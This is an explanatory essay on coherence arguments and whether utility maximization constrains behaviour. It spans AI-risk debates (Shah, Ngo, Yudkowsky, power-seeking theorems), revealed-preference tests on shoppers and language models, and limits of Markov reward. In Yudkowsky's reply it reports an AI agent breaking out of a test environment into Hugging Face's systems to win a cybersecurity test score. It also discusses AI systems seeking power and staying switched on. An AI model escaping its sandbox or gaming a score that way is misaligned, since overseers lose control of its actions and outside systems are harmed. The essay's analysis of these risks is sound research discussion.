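Ngo was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, because strong optimization would remove any waste that people could easily spot. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not quite establish this, because it concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical lotteries with known odds, while Yudkowsky's claim was about how agents with imperfect information behave over time. To connect the two, one has to specify what the preferences are about. Ngo agrees with Shah that if they are about whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent. He therefore tried preferences about states, where the agent wants to spend its time in the states it likes best, regardless of the order it visits them in.

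This version implies that the traveller is irrational, but it also excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. In the year 3000 there may be no record of whether anyone read it in 2500, so no single state of the world determines whether the author succeeded. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many moral rules, such as keeping promises, also concern what someone did and not just how things turned out. If the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe implies its whole past, so a ranking of states could capture these goals. But that ranking could then depend on anything in the past, and would be as permissive as a ranking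 of histories.

We can also excuse the traveller's loop in several ways. One is to suppose that the traveller is indifferent between all states, and to the $150 too. Every route is then optimal, just as everything the robot did was optimal under the constant utility function. We can forbid agents to be indifferent too often, as Ngo considers doing, but then somebody has to set the limit.

Strange beliefs can justify travelling in circles as well as strange preferences can. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone will pay $20,000 to whoever completes the loop. That chance is worth $200 on average, and the tickets cost $150. If no one pays, the traveller may have believed all along that the prize was more likely on the second loop. For any finite series of actions there are starting beliefs that justify it, even if the agent updates them correctly on everything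 it sees. Ngo points out that we could require the beliefs to be reasonable, but that people disagree about which beliefs are.

Finally, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. By the end of the loop they are slightly older and remember San Jose. Ngo compares this to refusing an ice cream and then accepting one a second later. The two offers lead to different states, because only the second leaves the person with an ice cream and a memory of refusing one, though most people would say the person had changed their mind. We usually ignore such details, and are usually right to, but sometimes they matter a great deal. For example, a traveller who has just learned that San Jose is dull has a good reason to treat the next ticket differently.

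Ngo concludes that the claim about coherence is non-trivial only if we sort outcomes by features that people consider important, leave out goals that extend over time, require reasonable beliefs and limit indifference. The theorems don't cover these conditions, so they no longer support the claim. Ngo prefers to talk openly about "goal-directedness", which is also subjective but allows for the goals people have. In a later note, Ngo expresses doubts about the two definitions but stands by the overall argument.

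### Restoring the content

Someone suggested to Shah that the argument about histories loses much of its force if we know how a system would behave in every situation, and not just what it did once. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is then not vacuous. But the indicator function fits even a complete policy, so testing many situations helps only if the outcomes stay the same from one test to the next.

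If the traveller is a program, we can restore it to the same state before each test. We offer it a choice between two complete itineraries, X and Y, then between Y and Z, then between Z and X. If it chooses X, then Y, then Z, it violates transitivity even though the options are whole trips. As with Maurice, it avoids the violation only if "X when the alternative was Y" counts as a different outcome from "X when the alternative was Z". The testers can rule this out before they start. That seems reasonable for a travel program and gives them a claim that could turn out false, but it is their own assumption, not part of the theorem. Shah added that the concession would not change the post's main conclusion about AI risk.

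A reader of Ngo's essay proposed a general rule for choosing the outcomes. We put two histories in the same group if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them, and let utilities depend only on the group. Evolution, companies and engineers are all optimization processes, and none of them distinguishes one random sequence of robot twitches from another. Under this rule, all the sequences therefore belong to one group, and no utility function can single out the sequence that occurred.

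This rule stops the indicator function from ranking one exact history above all the others. The robot still counts as a maximizer, because a function can give the highest utility to the whole group of pointless twitching, and the constant function is also still available. The traveller may still count as one too, because tour companies and bus operators distinguish a completed loop from a day at home, which puts the two histories in different groups. Ngo replied that the rule relies on facts about which goals people and other processes tend to have. If we know those facts, we can argue from them directly, and coherence arguments add little.

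John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, thinks the relevant theorems are about resources. A resource is something, like money or energy, that an agent uses to get other things and doesn't value for itself. An agent wastes resources if it could have got the same things with less. This describes what seems wrong with the traveller better than transitivity does, since the complaint is that the traveller could have been in San Francisco with $1,000. Shah accepts that one can prove more this way, but only if there is a resource, the agent doesn't care how it is used, and the agent cares about something else that the resource can affect. The twitching robot fails the third condition, and a traveller who enjoys spending money on trains fails the second.

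An observer also has to know what the agent knows. A bookmaker who gets private news will change the odds for no reason that outsiders can see. The change looks like a reversal of preferences, but the bookmaker hasn't wasted anything.

Daniel Filan made a similar suggestion when reviewing Shah's post about a year after it appeared. Filan considered its main argument proven, and useful because it limits how one can validly argue that AI systems will have dangerous goals. But Filan would call it a coherence argument to say that an agent won't agree to give away unlimited dollars for nothing, and that claim does imply some goal-directedness. Shah replied that no theorem forbids an agent from doing this. Someone might give away all their money because they think the recipient shares their aims and will use it better, or because they value the recipient's happiness.

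Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky did not intend. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky meant that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. Kosoy agreed that the model is vacuous without further constraints, and suggested restricting it to what Kosoy calls instrumental reward functions. Roughly, such a reward can depend on the past only through what the past implies about future observations. If two routes to San Francisco leave the traveller with the same prospects, the reward from then on must be the same for both. Similarly, a robot can't earn a reward for having twitched in a certain pattern if that pattern has no bearing on what it will observe later.

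This restriction is precise and doesn't require anyone to judge which features of the world are important. But it still allows the constant function, and it excludes the author's thousand-year book if all records of earlier readers have disappeared. It also has little effect on a traveller who carries receipts, since the receipts could affect what the traveller observes later.

### Coherence as a pressure

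Grace answers Shah differently, by arguing that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, and not on its behaviour alone. An observer can invent preferences that fit what an agent does, but this doesn't make the agent coherent. For example, a traveller might want to be at home with as much money as possible, but buy a ticket whenever an advertisement appears. A preference for travelling in loops would fit the purchases, but the traveller doesn't have that preference. The loop was a loss by the traveller's own standards, so the traveller has a reason to change, perhaps by avoiding advertisements. Grace argues that such reasons push agents towards coherence, and that agents become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

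On this view, the twitching robot is not a counterexample. It has no preferences, so it loses nothing by its own standards and faces no pressure to become more coherent. AI Impacts concludes that advanced AI systems will face some of this pressure, and arguably some pressure to become more goal-directed, if they are at least minimally goal-directed to begin with.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that Grace never satisfactorily defines these internal preferences. Grace's closest attempt at a definition, in a footnote, relies on behaviour, which brings back the original problem. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the argument to a neural network, because nobody can simply look up a network's preferences. The gap seems less serious when the argument is applied to people, who can often say what they regret.

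It is also uncertain what behaviour the pressure to be coherent would produce. A traveller with circular preferences can become coherent by deciding that San Francisco is best and staying there, or by deciding that the loop is worth $150. Only the first makes the traveller behave more like someone with a destination. One reader of Shah's post suggested that if part of an AI system is goal-directed, that part will tend to get rid of the rest. Shah found this plausible, but noted that a proof would need some assumption about the other parts to ensure that the goal-directed part wins.

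### Keeping options open

A traveller who goes in circles and a robot that twitches are both harmless. People worry about coherent AI systems mainly because of instrumental convergence, the further idea that certain means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of ends. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of this idea to argue that AI systems will seek power. Some of the support for instrumental convergence comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that in many environments most reward functions over states favour actions that keep more options open. It matters here whether this result also holds for utility functions over whole histories.

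A small example suggests that the answer depends on the kind of history. A robot first rolls either left into a cupboard, where it loses power, or right into a hall with three doors. Its program then issues command 1, 2 or 3. Each command takes the robot through a different door if it is in the hall, but has no effect if it is in the cupboard. The four possible final states are the cupboard and the three rooms behind the doors. If we rank these in a random order, each is equally likely to come first, so the robot should go right in three rankings out of four.

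If histories include the commands, there are six to rank, three that begin with left and three that begin with right. A random ranking puts a left history first half the time, so keeping options open gives no advantage. If we rank only what the robot observes, the advantage returns, because the cupboard looks the same whatever the program does. The advantage grows in longer runs. Suppose there are ten commands instead of one, and every series of commands leads to a different series of observations in the hall. Each side then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 command histories. The right side also has 59,049 observation histories, but the left has only one.

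One might count the cupboard as a single history, since a robot without power issues no commands, and then the advantage returns here too. But a policy also specifies what to do after a shutdown, and Shah's utility function gives points for doing it. So the function that makes every policy optimal belongs to a class in which most functions don't favour keeping options open. Someone who argues that every agent maximizes some utility function, and that most utility functions favour staying switched on, is using two different classes of function.

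Other work gives the idea limited support. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and finds that rational choice is then biased towards options that leave more choices for later. Gallow considers this weak support for the fear that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about a utility function that an agent uses internally to make plans, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) suspects people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to have made any meaningful predictions. This is much the same complaint as the one against targets chosen after the fact.

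### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

Yudkowsky responded to Shah's argument in a comment under the post in the second half of 2026. Suppose, he wrote, that someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A money pump can then take three cents from them per round. He argued that almost any training environment that grades an AI system on later outcomes will penalize such circular strategies, and that natural selection does the same to animals. Training would also remove an enormous preference for histories with circular trades, if a system had one. Yudkowsky gave the Hugging Face incident as a practical example. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a high score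 on a cybersecurity test.

One reply divided the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things, such as acquiring power. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough on its own, because an agent may want something else. For instance, it may want to avoid all planning and act at random, and be extremely good at that. Yudkowsky's remark about training is a legitimate way to supply the first part. The respondent strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no theorem guarantees this, which leaves an opening for people who want to build safer ones.

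This seems right, and it explains why Yudkowsky's argument isn't empty. The people who train a system choose what to grade before they see what it does, so they can't adjust the target to fit the behaviour. But the argument depends on what they grade. If they look only at where the traveller ends up and how much money is left, training should eliminate the loop. If they are training a tour guide and grade the whole trip, training should preserve the loop and produce an agent with preferences over histories.

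Another participant then said that the term "coherence arguments" covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and that critics keep defining the term narrowly in order to knock the arguments down. The respondent answered that people have normally used the term for the claim that effective agents act like utility maximizers, not for predictions about how companies will train AI systems.

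To show that the assumption about outcomes matters, the respondent described a pretend stock market in a high school. The pupils don't care how much pretend money they have at the end of the lesson, but they love making prices show funny numbers such as 666, so nobody takes the obvious opportunities for easy profit. The other participant objected that pupils who trade like this will soon run out of money and anyone who trades coherently will then dominate, so markets push towards coherence even if no trader wants to be coherent. The respondent replied that for AI the assumption is the main thing in dispute, since anyone who accepts that a superintelligent system will care almost exclusively about outcomes has already accepted most of the case for worrying about it.

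## Shoppers and how much a consistency test rules out

Economists who study shopping usually decide what counts as an outcome before they look at any purchases. An outcome is a bundle, the quantity of each good the shopper takes home. It doesn't include the route to the shop or the goods left on the shelf. A single utility function over bundles then has to fit every trip. This rules out some patterns of purchases, because the shopper can often afford the same bundle on more than one trip.

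Suppose a shopper with an income of 10 buys only cereal and milk. In the first week cereal costs 1 and milk costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 units of cereal and 4 of milk, written (2, 4). In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys (4, 2). Both purchases cost 10. But (4, 2) would have cost only 8 in the first week, and (2, 4) would have cost only 8 in the second.

In the first week, the shopper could have had (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on another unit of milk, making (4, 3). They took (2, 4) instead, so u(2, 4) is at least u(4, 3). If more is always better, u(4, 3) is greater than u(4, 2), so u(2, 4) is also greater than u(4, 2). In the second week they took (4, 2) when they could have had (3, 4), so by the same reasoning u(4, 2) is greater than u(2, 4), which contradicts the first result. Even an observer who sees both receipts before choosing a utility function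 won't find one that fits them and always favours more goods.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any circle of these preferences that includes a strict one. The circle can include two purchases, as here, or more.

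The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is the only restriction. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a version of his theorem in which a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits it. "Strictly increasing" means that having more of one good and no less of any other is always better.

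The proof constructs the function from the prices and the shopper's purchases. Suppose the shopper had bought (4, 3) in the first week and (3, 4) in the second. Each bundle cost 10 when the shopper bought it and would have cost 11 in the other week, so neither purchase reveals a preference over the other. We can score any bundle by the lower of its costs in the two weeks. Everything the shopper could afford in the first week cost at most 10 that week, so it scores at most 10, and (4, 3) scores exactly 10. The same goes for (3, 4) in the second week. The shopper therefore maximizes this score in both weeks.

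We wrote this function down by copying prices off the receipts, so it is clearly a target chosen after the fact. The claim that such a function exists still rules something out, because none exists for the original purchases. The economist fixes a class of functions beforehand, and anyone may then search that class for one that fits.

The class has to leave out the constant utility function, which fits every record of purchases, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, just as it fitted every policy of the lamp robot. Afriat's theorem excludes it with a condition called local non-satiation, which requires that every bundle has a better one very close to it. If a function that meets this condition fits a record, then so does one that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, extra units of a good never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of it). These stronger conditions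 therefore rule out no additional records, and no set of receipts could refute concavity alone.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of how the shopper decides. Someone who always spends half their money on cereal and half on milk never violates GARP, because their purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. But they may never have compared two bundles.

### Comparing shoppers with chance

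A shopper's record can pass GARP because the shopper has steady preferences, or because almost any choices the shopper could have made would have passed. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe several ways to tell these cases apart. The most popular comes from Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 calculated how often a shopper choosing at random from the same budgets would fail.

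In the example, the first week's budget line runs from 10 units of cereal and no milk to 5 units of milk and no cereal. In the second week, the shopper could also afford the bundles on this line with at most 3⅓ units of cereal, which make up a third of it. The shopper could also have afforded a third of the second week's line in the first week. The shopper fails the test only if both purchases fall in these thirds, so someone who chooses uniformly at random along each line fails one time in nine.

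We can also read this as a prediction. After the shopper buys (2, 4) in the first week, GARP implies that they will buy less than 3⅓ units of cereal in the second, which rules out a third of what they could buy. If they had bought (6, 2) in the first week, GARP would rule out nothing in the second.

More observations make the test much harder to pass. If a random shopper faces each pair of prices for ten weeks, they fail about 97% of the time. Watching for longer helps here, though it didn't against the history version of the objection, because the economist has to use the same function over bundles in week 20 as in week 1.

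However, more observations add little if the budgets are badly placed. Suppose the shopper's income rises to 30 before the second week. Everything that uses up this income would have cost at least 15 at the first week's prices, so the shopper could not have afforded it then, and no pair of purchases can fail the test. Designers of experiments can avoid this, and tests differ enormously in how much they rule out. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experimental study of whether people consider their decisions separately or together, reports that random choices would pass one of its consistency tests about 43% of the time and another about once in ten million.

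The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory's predictive success as r − a, where r is the share of people who pass the test and a is the share of possible behaviour that would pass. In the two-week example a is 8/9, so the theory would score only about 0.01 if 90% of real shoppers passed, and about 0.11 if all of them did. A theory that allowed everything, as the indicator function does, would have r = 1 and a = 1, and so would score 0.

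But the result depends on how we assume random shoppers behave. Suppose that people who ignore prices still spend between 40% and 60% of their income on each good. They would never fall in the thirds that matter, so the two-week test would exclude none of them. One way to cheat in the stone example was to choose the alternatives, and here no choice of them is neutral. Some economists therefore draw random purchases from what people actually bought.

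### Households at the shops

The test is often weak on household data because, as Crawford and De Rock note, most consumer panels have many households and few observations of each. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) worry that a high pass rate might only mean that almost any behaviour would pass. They applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that using it can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

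Longer records have the opposite problem, that nearly everyone fails the test. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) examines 267 American households' purchases of soda and other drinks, with 39 to 52 observations for each. Only 16 households, or 6%, satisfied GARP. Such a strict test is not very informative either, since one careless purchase is enough to fail it.

Economists therefore measure how badly a shopper fails. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they multiply every budget by the same fraction before working out what the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the violations disappear. In the cereal example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so the index is 0.8, and the shopper behaves as if they wasted up to 20% of their money. A trader could run the money pump by buying each bundle in the week it cost 8 and selling it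 to the shopper in the week they paid 10, making 4 out of the 20 the shopper spent. An index of 1 means that there are no violations, or that any violations disappear with the slightest shrinking of the budgets.

A high index can be misleading for the same reason as a high pass rate. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) studied 494 grocery shoppers over as many as 26 four-week periods. About 84% of them violated GARP, but the average index was 0.95, which looks close to rational. They then made random behaviour the default hypothesis. They took the proportions in which each shopper bought the goods in each period, shuffled them across periods while keeping the shopper's budgets unchanged, and recalculated the index. They repeated this many times. If a shopper ignores prices, the index for the real record should be no higher than for the shuffled ones.

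At the 1% significance level, the test distinguished only 10% of the grocery shoppers from random ones, and at the 10% level it distinguished 40%. If the shoppers had all ignored prices, it would have distinguished at most 1% and 10% of them, so the data contain some evidence of maximization, but it is weak for most individuals. We can't tell from those people's receipts whether they shop at random.

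Cherchye and colleagues then tested a narrower theory, in which utility is the value of the groceries plus the money left over. It fitted worse, with a median index of 0.84 instead of 0.97, but it distinguished 24% of shoppers from random ones at the 1% level, more than twice as many as the earlier theory. A theory that rules out more behavior can therefore have stronger evidence for it, even when it fits people's choices less closely.

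Another weakness of household records is that economists rarely see everything people buy. Suppose our shopper also bought a newspaper in the second week, and that a newspaper would have cost 3 in the first. The second week's shopping would then have cost 11 in the first week, more than the shopper had, and the contradiction disappears. Crawford and De Rock cite Hal Varian's proof that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, some values for them will always make the record pass. An unseen purchase can remove a contradiction just as an extra detail in the description of an outcome can, but it is easier to overlook.

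### Choices in experiments

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested a large sample of people in the Netherlands. The blog post *Who is rational?* (2011) puts the sample at 1,182 households. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. The tokens in the two accounts stand in for cereal and milk. For each decision, a computer drew a new budget line at random, so adding a token to one account might mean giving up two or three in the other. The budget lines cross often, which makes the test demanding.

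Consistency varied widely. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues reported that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth, even after the economists controlled for income, education and family structure.

The correlation between consistency and wealth is good evidence that the consistency score measures something about people, because the calculation doesn't use wealth and the two could easily have been unrelated. It doesn't prove that consistent choices make people rich. Everyone gets the maximum score on the indicator function, so those scores couldn't correlate with wealth.

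The goods in a consistency test can include money given to other people. Cherchye and colleagues also applied their shuffling test to an earlier experiment in which people each made 50 choices about how much money to keep and how much to give away. At the 1% level, the test distinguished 72% of the 76 people who could give to one other person from random choosers, and 83% of the 65 who could give to either of two others. Both figures far exceed the 10% for groceries. The theory was the same, but the experiment had more choices per person and budgets designed for the purpose.

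### Language models

Researchers have given the same kind of test to language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports an early experiment with budget decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes the risk version, in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and one account, picked at random, pays out. GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. Its scores were 0.27 to 0.28 above those of random choices on the same budgets, and people's were 0.24 to 0.27 above. Random choices must therefore have averaged about 0.72, which is most of GPT-3.5's score.

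Later work found that the score depends on how the test is set up. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the early tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it substantially less consistent with GARP.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which several models chose between investment portfolios. The models traded risk against return much as textbook investors do. But they often failed a test called reflexivity, which requires that a portfolio be as good as itself. A model would put more weight on one of two identical portfolios when the researchers changed their labels or order.

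Fine individuation could excuse this by counting one portfolio under two names as two outcomes. But the researchers had defined a portfolio by its economic content, so it was possible for the models to fail the test, and they did. Outcomes are harder to define when prompts are freely written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such tests treat the prompt roughly as a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle, a use the classical theory was not developed for.

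### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen thought that the idea of testing choices for internal consistency was confused. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. If the outcomes are described as "an apple" and "nothing", the guest has reversed a preference. But the choices make sense to anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last apple.

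The objection also applies to our shopper, who in both weeks bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If they treat a high price as a sign of quality, both purchases make sense. Two people might also have made the purchases. Cherchye and colleagues imagine a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob always buys the reverse, and who goes to the shop is random. If Bob went in the first week and Ann in the second, they would have produced exactly our receipts. Neither has changed their preferences, and each would pass GARP alone.

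Sen is right that the receipts don't show that anyone was irrational. They do refute the claim that one unchanging, strictly increasing utility function over cereal and milk explains both purchases, which is the only claim GARP tests. That claim already includes the external element Sen asks for, because it assumes that bundles are the outcomes, that more is better, and that prices affect what people can afford but not what they want. The last assumption is doubtful in a shop but much safer in an experiment, where nobody can learn anything about the quality of the money from the price of a token.

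Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply to Sen by building the norm into the theory. They require a choice to be the best of the options the norm permits, rather than the best of all those available. The guest then has one preference, for an apple over nothing, and a norm against taking the last apple. This is a good answer if someone states the norm before the guest chooses. Someone who writes the norm afterwards can always forbid whatever the guest didn't take, and then no guest could be inconsistent.

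## Small decision problems and the tasks a Markov reward cannot express

Economists make their claims about shoppers testable by deciding beforehand what counts as an outcome. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train programs by rewarding them, make a similar decision about what the reward may depend on. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If the reward may depend on anything, the hypothesis is as true of the twitching robot as of a chess program. But in the field's standard model, the reward may depend only on the present situation, and in small examples we can count the tasks that this restriction rules out.

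### States, rewards and discounting

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities, so two robots that take the same action in the same state have the same chance of reaching each next state, however they got there. A Markov reward function also ignores earlier history. It assigns a number to each state or to each combination of state and action, and in some versions the number also depends on the next state. A policy in this model usually gives one action for each state, so it needs far fewer entries than the lamp robot's table, which had one for each history.

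Later rewards usually count for less. We choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward rₜ that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. The value of a policy is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy is optimal if no policy has a higher value from the starting state.

### Rewarding a single policy

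This restriction does not answer the objection by itself, because the indicator function still works with one entry per state instead of one per history. If the reward is 1 for the action a policy takes in the current state and 0 for any other action, that policy gets more reward than any policy that behaves differently. The claim that an agent's behaviour is optimal for some Markov reward therefore excludes no behaviour that depends only on the state.

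A stricter rule, under which the reward may depend on the state but not on the action, does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a traveller goes round three towns forever, although they could stay in any of them. If the towns are worth 5, 3 and 1 per visit and γ is 0.9, a traveller who starts in the best town gets 50 by staying there and about 31.4 by going round. No other values make the loop strictly best, because a traveller who stops in a town worth at least as much as each of the others earns at least as much at every later step as one who moves on. If all three towns are worth the same, the loop ties with every other route.

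One trip round the loop can therefore refute the claim that the traveller is maximizing a reward on towns and is not indifferent between them. This is true only because the reward can't depend on journeys. If it could depend on actions, a reward of 1 for each onward ticket would make the loop strictly best.

### A robot with two shifts

Rewards on states and actions also have limits, but these appear only when we compare several policies. Suppose a robot works a morning shift and an evening shift every day, either sweeping the floor or watering the plants in each. Its owner wants both jobs done every day, in either order. She needs a reward that ranks "sweep, then water" and "water, then sweep" equally, and above sweeping twice or watering twice. The state is just the time of day, which alternates whatever the robot does.

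No Markov reward does this. Suppose the owner tries these numbers:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 3 | 2 |
| Water | 1 | 4 |

Sweeping and then watering earns 7 a day, and watering and then sweeping earns 3, for a total of 10. Sweeping twice and watering twice earn 5 each, which also totals 10. The totals match for any numbers, because each pair of policies uses every entry in the table once. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the higher total, so no choice of numbers can make this happen. The totals also match with discounting. If γ is 0.9 per shift, it multiplies every morning entry by about 5.26 and every evening entry by about 4.74, whichever policy uses them.

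There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, and a Markov reward can produce only 8 of them, because the ranking depends only on which job has the higher reward in the morning, which has the higher reward in the evening, and whether the morning or evening difference in reward is larger. There are also 15 possible sets of top-ranked policies. A Markov reward can produce 9 of these, including all four sets with a single member, as the trivial construction guarantees.

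So the claim that some Markov reward matches the owner's ranking is wrong for 16 of the 24 rankings, but some Markov reward makes the robot's actual policy optimal whatever that policy is. Because of the limit on what Markov rewards can express, a claim that some reward fits can be false, but only if it is about how several policies compare. We have to ask the owner how they compare, because we can't learn that by watching the robot follow one of them.

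### Three kinds of task

The two-shift problem is a version of one in a paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob maximizes reward, and Alice wants a Markov reward that conveys her task to him. The paper considers three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. All the others are unacceptable.
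- An ordering of policies. Alice might call some great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a nearer target within twenty.

Abel and colleagues use two standards for sets of policies. Under the strict one, all acceptable policies must have the same value, and every unacceptable policy must have a lower one. Under the looser one, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. The instruction "anything except watering twice" meets only the looser standard. If the other three policies tie, watering twice must tie with them because of the matching totals. But if the owner pays more for sweeping than for watering in both shifts, watering twice earns less than any other policy.

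Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and requires the agent to take a different action in each state, like the robot's two jobs. Alice can't make this task expressible by choosing another discount factor, or even by changing how the states follow one another.

Another of their examples is less troubling. Alice accepts only a policy that takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in a second state, which the agent never reaches. No reward can rank this policy above one that takes action 2 in both states, because the two policies behave identically. The lamp robot's table also had entries that were never used.

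Other cases look like tasks someone might want. A robot on a grid can't learn from a Markov reward to keep moving in one direction, when any direction will do, if its state is only its position. In a web summary of the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both directions are optimal on every square, then taking one step clockwise and one step back is optimal too. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and the robot's position doesn't include that information.

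One step in the 2021 proofs explains what these cases have in common. Call two policies neighbours if they differ in exactly one state. Any suboptimal policy can become optimal through changes to one state at a time that never lower its value. If a reward ranks every policy in a set above all policies outside it, these changes never lead out of the set. Any member must therefore be reachable from any other by moving between neighbours inside the set. The robot's two acceptable policies differ in both shifts, so every route between them passes through an unacceptable policy. The condition is demanding. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each has 8 neighbours among the other 80, so at most a tenth of the possible two-policy sets can meet it.

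### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take an environment and a task and either produce a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. The algorithms use the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take a particular action in a particular state. The requirement that one policy beat another by at least some margin ε is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express Alice's task.

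The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours. In the robot's case, it requires the two acceptable policies to have the same value v, and sweeping twice and watering twice to have values of at most v − ε each. The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so 2v can be at most 2v − 2ε, which means ε can't be above zero. A suitable reward needs a positive ε, so the algorithm reports that none exists.

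The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes Alice's description of the task, which may be enormous. With 40 states and three actions, there are more than 10¹⁹ policies to order. The algorithms also require rewards that can take any numerical value. If Alice may use only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

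To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on them. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transitions. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different. The counterexamples are therefore not isolated cases, but these results don't measure how often a Markov reward fails for tasks that people want, since people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random.

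A second experiment tested whether a program can learn from a reward that the algorithm has designed. The agent moved on a textbook four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire moved at right angles to the direction of progress and relied on slipping to get past. The program learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, in 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes. With the designed reward, it quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that matched the acceptable ones slightly less well. Abel and colleagues don't consider either reward better, since the two rewards convey different aims.

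Alice may also want one reward to work in several environments, much as economists want one utility function to fit a shopper's purchases at different prices. Such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In the paper's example, an agent should take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. In one environment action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so the agent ends up on the left. In the other the meanings are reversed, so it ends up on the right. No reward that depends only on states can favour the left in one environment and the right in the other. But if the reward may depend on actions, Alice can make it work in both environments by giving a reward of 1 for the prescribed action in each state. Testing a single policy in new environments can therefore rule out the claim that it optimizes some reward only if the reward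 can't simply be given for the prescribed actions.

### A fifth axiom

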